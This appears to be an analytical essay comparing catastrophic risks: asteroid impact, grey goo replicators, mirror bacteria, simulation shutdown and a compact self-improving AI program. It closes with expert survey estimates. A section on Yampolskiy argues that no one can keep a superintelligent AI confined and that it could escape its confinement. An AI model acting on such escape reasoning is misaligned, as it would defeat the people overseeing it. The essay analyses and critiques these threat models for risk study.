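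Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view in spring 2025. The estimate did not change for most of a year because no one could see the asteroid, and most people expected to wait until 2028 for new observations. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives the dates as 18 and 26 February and the asteroid's width as roughly 60 metres. EarthSky reports that NASA ruled out a lunar impact as well on 5 March. The asteroid should miss the Moon by about 21,200 km.

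Estimates of the core-algorithm risk may also stay the same for years, but that could be because nobody has made an observation that would change them. Astronomers knew which observation they needed and when a telescope could make it. People who disagree about a core algorithm haven't agreed on any test that would settle the question, other than building one.

### Drexler's doubling calculation

Asteroids are dangerous because of their size and speed. Grey goo is closer to the core-algorithm story, because it starts with something tiny that multiplies. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things by putting molecules in chosen places. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce his calculation of how fast one could copy itself:

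1. The machine needs several arms, a tape of instructions, a tape reader and a simple computer. Together these contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but Drexler allowed a billion to be safe.
2. It places a million atoms a second, about as fast as a quick enzyme processes molecules. It therefore copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is similar to the time a bacterium needs in good conditions.
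3. Each copy makes further copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. A single machine that did all the work itself would make 36 copies in that time. With every copy working, there are 36 doublings, and the population reaches

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}.$$

In Drexler's example, self-replicating machines in a bottle of chemicals would weigh a ton in less than a day. If each machine weighs about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ kg, they would match the mass of all life on Earth after about 108 doublings, or 30 hours. But Drexler pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before the machines outweighed the Earth.

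Growth stops when the material runs out, but the size of the supply has little effect on when that happens. A supply ten times as large would last only 55 minutes longer. A limit can protect people only if it slows the doubling while there are still few replicators.

Wear might keep self-replicating machines from multiplying. Freitas and Merkle point out that calculations of this growth treat the machines as immortal, although real ones would age, break or switch to other work. These losses slow growth but prevent it only if the average machine makes less than one working replacement. The growth factor $r$ for a self-improving program has the same threshold of 1.

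### Freitas on materials, energy and heat

Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate of how fast machines could consume the living world. He called the process "ecophagy", or eating the ecosystem, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He thought the simplest machine that could digest every kind of living thing would need about 70 million atoms and at least 100 seconds to copy itself.

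He first ignored every limit except the amount of carbon in living things. If each machine puts new parts to work as soon as it makes them, the total mass after time $t$ is

$$M(t) = M_0\, e^{t/\tau},$$

where $M_0$ is the mass of the first machine and $\tau$ is the copying time. The first machine weighs $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kg, and life on Earth contains about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ kg of carbon. The mass has to grow by a factor of about $e^{76}$, so with $\tau = 100$ seconds the machines would use up the carbon in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

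Freitas then considered what would slow them down.

Machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres a second would need almost a month to spread around the world from one place. This delay protects people against an accident in a single laboratory but offers little protection against an attacker, who could cut it to about 40 minutes by releasing machines at a million evenly spaced sites.

Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, so living things are a better source of it. The existing designs used far more sulphur than living things contain. Waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, but Freitas expected that designers could avoid most such shortages by choosing other elements.

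Rock holds almost no usable energy. Plants and animals on land hold about $10^8$ joules per square metre, ten times what bright sunshine delivers in an eight-hour day. Grey goo machines would therefore get both their fuel and their building material from plants and animals.

**Waste heat.** This is the strictest limit. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat for every kilogram of machines. Life on Earth has a mass of about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kg, so converting it would release about $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules. The Earth can lose the extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to radiate the Sun's heat as well. The shortest possible time is

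$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - P_{\text{Sun}}},$$

where $E$ is the waste heat, $R$ is the Earth's radius, $T$ is its surface temperature in kelvin, $\varepsilon$ measures how well the surface radiates, $\sigma$ is a physical constant and $P_{\text{Sun}}$ is the heat that arrives from the Sun.

In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth's normal temperature is 281 kelvin, or 8°C. An Earth 4°C warmer radiates only about $10^{16}$ watts more than it receives. Dividing the waste heat by this number gives $5 \times 10^7$ seconds, or about 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter, until they burned their food or boiled the water they needed to process it. Freitas worked out minimum times for the final stage, when the machines would consume most of the biomass:

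| Earth's temperature in the model | At 100 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds and the temperature could not exceed 27°C, the heat limit would end exponential growth after they had converted only 0.001% of the biomass. Freitas concluded that infrared satellites could spot the heat in time. Machines slow enough to avoid notice would need many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. To outpace that regrowth, the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year.

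### Where the limits are weaker

The right-hand column of the table shows how much the result depends on efficiency. Drexler thought that careful, nearly reversible chemistry might release as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram, and Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, conjectured that the figure could approach zero in special cases. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient and that early machines would give off a lot of waste heat, especially if they had to digest every kind of organism.

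The cryptographer Hal Finney objected in May 2000 that Freitas had compared crude attackers, less efficient than green plants, with extremely advanced defenders that could inspect every cell on the planet. Yudkowsky agreed. Freitas's own figures support the complaint. He estimated that plant growth takes about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and at that rate the 20 months would shrink to seven or eight. His plan to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell once a year would require about $10^{21}$ tiny robots. On another mailing list, Peter McCluskey questioned the assumption that all the waste heat would limit the machines by forcing them to work at higher temperatures.

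Freitas also described "grey dust", airborne machines that would leave much less time for a response. They would run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide rather than from plants. He calculated that machines 550 nanometres across, including a shield against ultraviolet light, could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If wind didn't limit their spread, a single machine's descendants would block 1% of the Earth's sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2 days, so people who noticed the first 1% would have three and a half hours to act.

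Sensitive dust monitors might help, since detecting the machines at one hundred-millionth of their final population would leave about 14 hours to respond. Freitas proposed that a million sites, roughly one per town, each launch 88 kg of non-replicating robots that would sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. Once the dust had blocked the Sun, it could no longer grow exponentially, so the defenders could catch up. This defence only works if somebody has already built and distributed the robots, so protection depends more on preparation than on physical limits.

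Freitas thought such machines would take a deliberate effort, either a long design project or experiments in creating artificial life, and were unlikely to arise by accident. He therefore recommended an immediate international moratorium on artificial-life experiments with physical machines that forage for themselves. He would let software simulations continue, since researchers would need them to prepare a defence.

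### Whether anyone could build an assembler

Freitas's limits matter only if assemblers are possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel prize in 1996, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they are impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his claim that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Smalley reasoned that because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around a reaction only a few atoms wide and too sticky to release an atom at the right moment.

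In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work. Drexler had proposed devices that guide reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely, which doesn't require a separate finger for each atom. Enzymes already control reactions without such fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome can do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work only in water, which would severely limit what they could make. The Foresight Institute published a reply saying this was untrue, since researchers had for almost twenty years been reporting enzymes that work without water. The institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none willing to endorse the argument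 about water.

Drexler had the better of this exchange, though his own side published part of it. Smalley tried to show that molecular assemblers are impossible, and he had to concede that cells contain something similar. But refuting an impossibility proof is much easier than building the machine. No one has built Drexler's assembler, which would make stiff, diamond-like solids, whereas ribosomes make flexible chains, mostly in water.

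Drexler came to think that grey goo received too much attention. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concluded that useful molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. A small factory could build a second, and the two could build two more, while all of them stayed in place and depended on people for power, instructions and purified chemicals. Growth would still be exponential, but it would stop when someone cut off the supply. A machine that lives in the wild would also have to move, find food and digest it, which are abilities that are hard to design and that a factory doesn't need. Drexler still accepted that runaway replicators are possible in theory, so someone could try to build them on purpose.

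The useful part of a core algorithm is harder to separate from the dangerous part. A factory is just as useful if it can't forage for raw materials, but a learner that can handle only the tasks its designers prepared it for is much less useful than one that can learn anything. People who want the benefits of general intelligence would therefore have a reason to build the ability that worries others. They might still limit the learner in some ways, such as by denying it access to its own code or the internet.

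### Mirror life

Bacteria already copy themselves from common materials, so a biological version of grey goo wouldn't require a new kind of machine. The closest current concern is mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

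*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article by 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024 with a technical report of about 300 pages, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and break down invaders with molecules that have to fit them, and many of these wouldn't fit a mirror bacterium, so the scientists feared it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and other predators might struggle to digest it. It could still feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

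Some of the group had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The group thought that making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

One dispute since then is over how well a mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong form for it, so it might grow slowly. Supporters of the warning reply that some bacteria can live on simple nutrients, and that even slow growth could be dangerous if nothing killed the bacteria.

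Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Mirror proteins could be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a distant prospect and that work on the molecules should continue. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it would make mirror proteins much easier to produce but would also supply one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell.

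Scientists debated these limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO advisory committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. No treaty deals specifically with mirror organisms, and the Biological Weapons Convention would cover only those made as weapons, so restraint still depends largely on researchers choosing not to start the work and funders choosing not to pay for it.

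Mirror life has stronger evidence behind it than grey goo in one respect, because ordinary bacteria show that cells can replicate in the wild. Researchers are uncertain how the rest of nature would respond to it. They can test mirror molecules against immune cells, but a full test would require making the organism they want to avoid. A core algorithm presents a similar problem, because the most direct way to find out whether it would grow into a superintelligence is to run it.

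### Physical limits and software

Grey goo and the core-algorithm scenario both begin with a small seed that someone has to make only once. In both, early growth may look harmless, and most of the change comes in the last few doublings. We can learn little from this similarity about whether either could happen, because exponential growth always depends on conditions that eventually change.

Researchers know a lot about those conditions for replicators. Every copy needs matter and energy, and must release waste heat. These rules apply to any design, including ones nobody has thought of. Freitas could therefore set limits on a machine that didn't exist, and his critics could dispute the efficiency he assumed without disputing how a warm planet loses heat.

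Some of the same reasoning applies to software. A program that runs on an ordinary computer and doubles its number of copies every hour would fill a billion computers after 30 hours. After that, it could make more copies only as fast as people or machines built more hardware, and the supply of electricity would limit it too.

But the core-algorithm claim is mainly about how capable each copy becomes, and no known law relates the amount of computing to the ability it can produce. Cannell's estimate of the hardware needed to run a brain-like program was a thousand times higher than Byrnes's. The two heat figures in Freitas's table also differ by a factor of a thousand, but measuring a machine's waste heat would show which column applied, whereas measuring a computer's electricity use doesn't show how intelligent its program is.

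A compact program would also be harder to detect than grey goo. Freitas expected satellites to detect replicators because converting the biosphere would warm the whole planet. The gaming graphics card that Byrnes thinks could run a human-level AI uses about 450 watts at full power, whether it is running that AI or a video game.

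## Hacking or ending a simulated world

If our universe is a computer simulation, it could end because someone outside stops the program or because something inside breaks it. Physics limits how fast asteroids or self-replicating machines could destroy the world, but it might not limit the simulation's operators, who could live under different physical laws.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It concerns *ancestor simulations*, in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its own forebears in enough detail that they have experiences. The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, summarises its conclusion, which is that at least one of these statements is true:

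1. Almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost all civilisations that could run them choose not to.
3. We are probably living in one.

Bostrom assumed that a computer could be conscious if it did the same computation as a brain. He also assumed that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should go by the share of people like them who are. Let $f_p$ be the share of civilisations like ours that become able to run ancestor simulations, $f_I$ the share of those that choose to, and $N$ the average number that each of them runs. If a simulated history has about as many people in it as a real one, the share of people who are simulated is

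$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p f_I N}{f_p f_I N + 1}.$$

$N$ could be enormous. By one estimate, which Greene calls conservative, an advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second. Suppose $N$ is a million. If 1% of civilisations become able to run simulations and 1% of those run them, 99% of people are simulated. If only one in a billion of the capable civilisations runs them, about 1 in 100,000 people are simulated.

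The argument therefore implies only that we probably live in a simulation unless $f_p$ or $f_I$ is extremely small. Nobody has measured either. Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence among the three statements, which gives a probability of about a third that we are simulated.

### Bostrom's ranking of shutdown

The operators of a simulated world could shut it down for their own reasons or because of something its inhabitants did. The inhabitants could also crash it by accident, perhaps by demanding more computation than the host machine can handle. Or they could deliberately exploit a flaw to gain information or control outside the simulation, and this might also crash the program or alarm the operators. *Simulation-hacking* is any act by the inhabitants that exploits the host system, crashes it or provokes a shutdown.

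Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly by how likely he thought they were. The shutdown of a simulation we live in came third, behind nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. An accident with grey goo came sixth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

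Bostrom's case for including shutdown has two premises: there is a significant probability that we live in a simulation, and the operators of a simulation could stop it at any time. He concluded that leaving shutdown off the list would be intellectually dishonest until someone refuted the simulation argument. This is a fair reason to list it, but ranking it third also requires some idea of how often operators stop simulations. If $s$ is the probability that we are simulated and the simulation has an average of $L$ years left to run, the chance of a shutdown in the next century is roughly

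$$s\left(1 - e^{-100/L}\right).$$

With $s$ at one third, the chance is about 3% if $L$ is a thousand years and about 1 in 30 million if $L$ is a billion years. The higher figure is over 4,000 times the risk from undiscovered large asteroids, and the lower one is about 200 times smaller than it. No one has any evidence about $L$. The world's survival so far doesn't help much in estimating it, because nobody inside a simulation would be left to record its shutdown.

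### Greene's argument against testing the hypothesis

In 2012 physicists led by Martin Savage at the University of Washington proposed a way to look for signs of a simulation. If the operators represent space as a grid of points, the grid might affect the energies and directions of the most energetic cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Greene argues that such experiments could be dangerous:

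1. If we live in an ancestor simulation, its operators may be using it to study how history would have gone under different conditions.
2. If its inhabitants discovered the truth and this changed the course of events, the results would no longer answer the operators' question.
3. Operators may stop a simulation that has stopped being useful.
4. An experiment that finds nothing has little value, because no observation can prove that we are not simulated.
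5. The end of our world would be many times worse than the knowledge would be good.

He concludes that nobody should run such an experiment without considering the risk of shutdown, and that its expected value may be negative. He compares it to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette, where the player either learns little or dies before he can use the answer. He says physicists would need extreme rewards to justify a particle-collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world.

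*Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog essay, replies that the operators would expect simulated people to wonder whether they are simulated, since the operators' own civilisation has probably wondered too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that merely discussing the subject is dangerous, but Greene is concerned instead with experiments whose results could occur only in a simulation. He accepts that philosophers would discuss the subject in an unsimulated world too.

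Critics have also questioned premise 2. People would still fight wars and worry about the climate after learning that they were simulated, and many already believe that someone created the world. Scientists in an unsimulated world could also wrongly convince everyone that it was a simulation, so the operators might want to see what would happen next. And if the operators suspect that they too are simulated, they may be especially interested in worlds whose inhabitants discover that they are. They might even shut down worlds where no one seems to be getting closer to that discovery, which would make it dangerous to avoid the experiment.

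Greene denies that his argument is a version of Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. His argument does differ, because it relies on a specific possibility and a large but finite loss. But this difference makes his conclusion depend on how probable premises 1 to 3 are. He estimates that probability from the habits of present-day programmers and researchers, who may have little in common with the simulation's operators.

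### Simulations inside simulations

Greene makes a separate argument about building ancestor simulations of our own. He imagines Margaret, a programmer who can run millions of simulations of her past life. To keep them from multiplying, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program herself. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that she is real, given that she runs it, the expected value of running it is

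$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

Margaret expects her copies to decide as she does, because they have the same reasons. Deciding to run the program is therefore evidence that she is one of millions of copies, which makes $p$ tiny and the expected value close to −1. But if she decides against it, the real Margaret probably did too, in which case there are no copies and she is real. Greene suggests that our civilisation may be in a similar position. If so, we should not run ancestor simulations, and we should also believe that we are not in one.

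This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence about the chooser's situation. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice would cause, and some of its defenders think it gives Margaret no stable answer. Running the program seems more likely to kill her the more she leans towards it, and less likely the more she leans away.

Unlike Margaret, we don't know what would end our world. Greene thinks simulations within simulations could demand unlimited work from the host computer, and he notes that programmers usually stop a program that does this. However, a computer in our world can perform only so many operations a second, whatever program it runs. Extra layers would slow the innermost simulations without requiring unlimited work from the host.

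Nested simulations could still strain the host if it normally saves work by skipping details that nobody notices. Branwen has suggested that each extra layer would make it harder for the host to work out which details it could skip. But this gives no estimate of how much extra work the host could handle.

### Yampolskiy's argument about escape

Yampolskiy asks how the inhabitants of a simulation might get out. Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, a draft also known as *How to Hack the Simulation?*, gives several motives, including access to greater computing power and a way to survive a shutdown. His main argument has three premises:

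1. In the long run, nobody can keep a superintelligent AI confined to a computer system.
2. If our world is a simulation, it is another such system, and it confines both us and any AI we build.
3. An AI that could escape from it could help us escape too.

If all three are true, people in a simulation could eventually escape with the help of a superintelligence. Yampolskiy also argues that if escape is impossible even with that help, then it must be possible in principle to confine an AI.

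Yampolskiy himself identifies a serious gap in the argument. A more intelligent being may be able to confine a less intelligent one, but not the reverse, so humans might fail to confine a superintelligence while even more intelligent operators could confine both. The first premise also comes from thinking about AI systems whose human keepers talk to them or connect them to other machines. A commenter on a forum post about *How to Escape From the Simulation*, the journal title of Yampolskiy's paper, raised the case of a simulation that receives no input from outside. Its inhabitants couldn't persuade an operator to help them, which Yampolskiy considers the easiest way out.

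Yampolskiy's best example of a hack from inside comes from the video game *Super Mario World*. In 2016, a player called SethBling used precise movements of the main character, Mario, to write a new program into the memory of an unmodified console. In less than an hour, he had turned the game into something like the game *Flappy Bird*. Yampolskiy infers that Mario could discover the trick himself if he were intelligent enough and his movements had the same effect on the memory.

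This shows that actions inside a program can change the program in ways its designers didn't intend. But SethBling relied on knowledge that players had gained by studying the game and console from outside. Many such tricks also fail if Mario is a single pixel out of place. Yampolskiy cites researchers who studied an Atari game system with standard scientific methods and learned very little about how it worked. A character inside the game would find this even harder because he couldn't open the console.

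Yampolskiy also collects ideas for crashing the simulation. One, published for April Fools' Day, is for 100 million people to meditate until the host packs them onto a few machines to save resources, and then all do something demanding at once. He notes that Bitcoin mining and the Large Hadron Collider have had no visible effect. This is weak evidence against a fragile simulation because, as he acknowledges, the loads may have been too small, or the operators may have restarted the world and wiped everyone's memories. No experiment could rule out the second explanation, since it would fit any apparent failure.

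Yampolskiy accepts that even preparing to escape could lead the operators to end the simulation. He says that people should treat specific methods as hazardous information, and that he and Bostrom both put all of humanity at some risk, however small, by publishing. But he also describes every new experiment in quantum mechanics as an attempt at hacking, which would mean that physicists have been making such attempts for about a century.

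### Arguments that we are not simulated

In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated the energy or power needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarser Earth that would still match the observations of neutrino detectors. All three requirements were either physically impossible or astronomically large. He concluded that no universe with the same physics as ours could simulate ours, but that a very different universe might.

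One reply is that the operators only need to simulate what people observe. Greene made this point before Vazza's paper, after some news reports said that physicists had proved we don't live in a simulation. The reports were about a 2017 result that ordinary computers can't simulate certain quantum systems quickly. Greene answered that a proof would have to show that no computer could produce our observations, whether or not it could simulate the quantum systems themselves. Similarly, the operators could put the right numbers on a neutrino detector's screen without simulating every particle that passes through the Earth.

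Another reply is that the operators' universe may have different laws and far more energy. This avoids Vazza's limits but weakens the case for believing in the simulation. Bostrom estimates the number of simulations from what our own descendants could build. If the operators' physics is unlike ours, we can infer very little from computers in our world about how many simulations their universe would contain.

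The physicist Mir Faizal and his colleagues go further in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) and call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They argue from mathematical results on undecidability, which show that no fixed set of formal rules can prove every truth. They hold that a complete theory of the universe must include the truths such rules miss, and that a computer, which can only follow an algorithm, could therefore reproduce only the computable part of physics.

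This argument seems to confuse running a world with answering every question about it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the cells will eventually all switch off, but an ordinary computer can run the game one step at a time. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and his colleagues would need to show two things that no known experiment shows: that physical events depend on something uncomputable, and that a computer couldn't imitate those events well enough to fool us.

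### Evidence and precautions compared with a core algorithm

Some observations could make the simulation hypothesis more probable. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in the universe, suggests looking for the effects of a finite grid, rounding errors in physical laws, and shortcuts that save computing. Greene thinks abnormalities could prove that we are simulated, but a grid might just mean that space itself comes in small units. Finding no grid would be evidence against only the cruder kinds of simulation.

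Running our own simulated universe might not tell us whether we live in a simulation either. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) considers what we could learn from whether intelligent life develops there and tries to simulate a universe of its own. It concludes that the results it discusses would be inconclusive.

Even if we proved that we are simulated, we wouldn't know how long the operators plan to run the program or what would make them stop. But researchers can get evidence about the danger itself in the case of a core algorithm, by measuring how a learner improves with scale or by searching widely for such an algorithm and not finding one.

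The same difference affects precautions. A laboratory can test a new learning algorithm on limited hardware without internet access, and stop if its abilities rise faster than expected. These steps could fail, but there is a clear reason to expect them to reduce the risk. There is no comparable reason to expect that avoiding a cosmic-ray experiment would make the simulation less likely to end. Hanson has advised people who might be simulated to be entertaining and take part in pivotal events, so that the operators keep the simulation running. Discovering that the universe is a simulation would be a highly pivotal event, so by that reasoning the experiment Greene fears might prolong the world.

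Greene's advice not to build ancestor simulations is the best candidate for a precaution, because he at least identifies a way they might burden the host. We would give up nothing by following it now, since nobody knows how to build one.

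## Expert estimates and a comparison of the four risks

Researchers have asked experts to estimate the probability of several of these catastrophes, but hardly any of the questions are about a compact program. The published figures are still a useful check, because a catastrophe that starts with a compact program can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind.

### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

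One of the first surveys put AI and nanotechnology in the same list. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
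|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

The AI row has the same figure for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that the participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They considered a nanotechnology accident, the item closest to grey goo, a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nanotechnology weapons. Asteroids weren't on the list, but some participants added them. Sandberg and Bostrom don't mention anyone adding the end of a simulation.

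Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they don't say how many people replied. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than most people do.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known list of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. His total was 1 in 6. He counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction. His list has no separate entry for grey goo or for the end of a simulation. The asteroid figure comes largely from astronomical records, but the AI figure is Ord's own judgement.

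In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament where experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, debated such risks for several months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. The superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

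### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which also ran the study of sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the group contacted people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It asked about extinction in three ways, and different people answered each version:

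| What might cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should be no higher than the first, but the median was twice as high. Naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates by making it more vivid. A question describing a secret program growing on somebody's laptop might inflate the answers in the same way.

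The researchers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ranged from 0% to 70%. When Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, that range was only 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' agreement adds little evidence because, as Kauk notes, they probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

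AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group analysed 1,580 responses, and the response rate was 10%. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and Sandkühler report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the newer survey, the share was 51% across all three wordings. The answers were 21 months old when published, and researchers at the leading AI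 companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

| Who answered, and when | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2019 | An "extremely bad" result from human-level AI | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
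| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with no date | 10% |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). These numbers don't form a trend, because different people were asked different questions. The choice of people can matter most. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard.

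Definitions of catastrophe vary as well. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers add more safeguards. The study counted any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a severe enough computer worm could qualify.

### Questions about rapid self-improvement

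The 2023 survey came closest to the core-algorithm claim when it asked about an intelligence explosion. Each participant answered one of three questions.

In one question, 299 people judged the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Of these people, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it was unlikely to be correct.

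Respondents answered the other two questions on the assumption that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. That question also counted machines that were vastly cheaper but not vastly more capable, so these researchers may have thought a sudden superintelligence less than 10% likely.

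These answers favour a transition that takes decades over one that takes months. They bear on steps 4 and 5 of the catastrophe argument, but not on whether the program is short, because a company with a million chips and an enormous body of code could meet the conditions in every question.

More recent estimates have the same limitation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found that 49% of his simulations produced a software intelligence explosion like the one Epoch AI describes. He attributes 45% of the uncertainty to how fast AI software becomes more efficient. But the explosion in his model comes from automated AI research, so the 49% is not the chance that a compact program would produce one on its own, or that anyone would be harmed.

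In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% thought human-level AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods are enough, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This gives some support to people like Byrnes who expect a new kind of learner. However, a breakthrough could be a long and expensive piece of engineering, and the sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field.

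The only published estimates that directly concern a compact learner are for single steps, such as Byrnes's estimate of a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run a human-level program. People have to make their own estimates for all the steps combined.

### The five steps with numbers

The table below applies two sets of invented inputs to the chain of steps. "Short" means no longer than the human genome, and the hardware is whatever a small company could buy. Each percentage is conditional on the earlier steps holding.

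| Step | Sceptical | Sympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A suitable short program exists | 90% | 99% |
| 2. It runs on hardware that a small company could buy | 5% | 60% |
| 3. Someone finds it within 30 years | 10% | 50% |
| 4. It becomes superhuman with little further human work | 20% | 60% |
| 5. It does so too fast or unexpectedly to contain, and does great harm | 10% | 40% |
| All five | 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 | 7%, or 1 in 14 |

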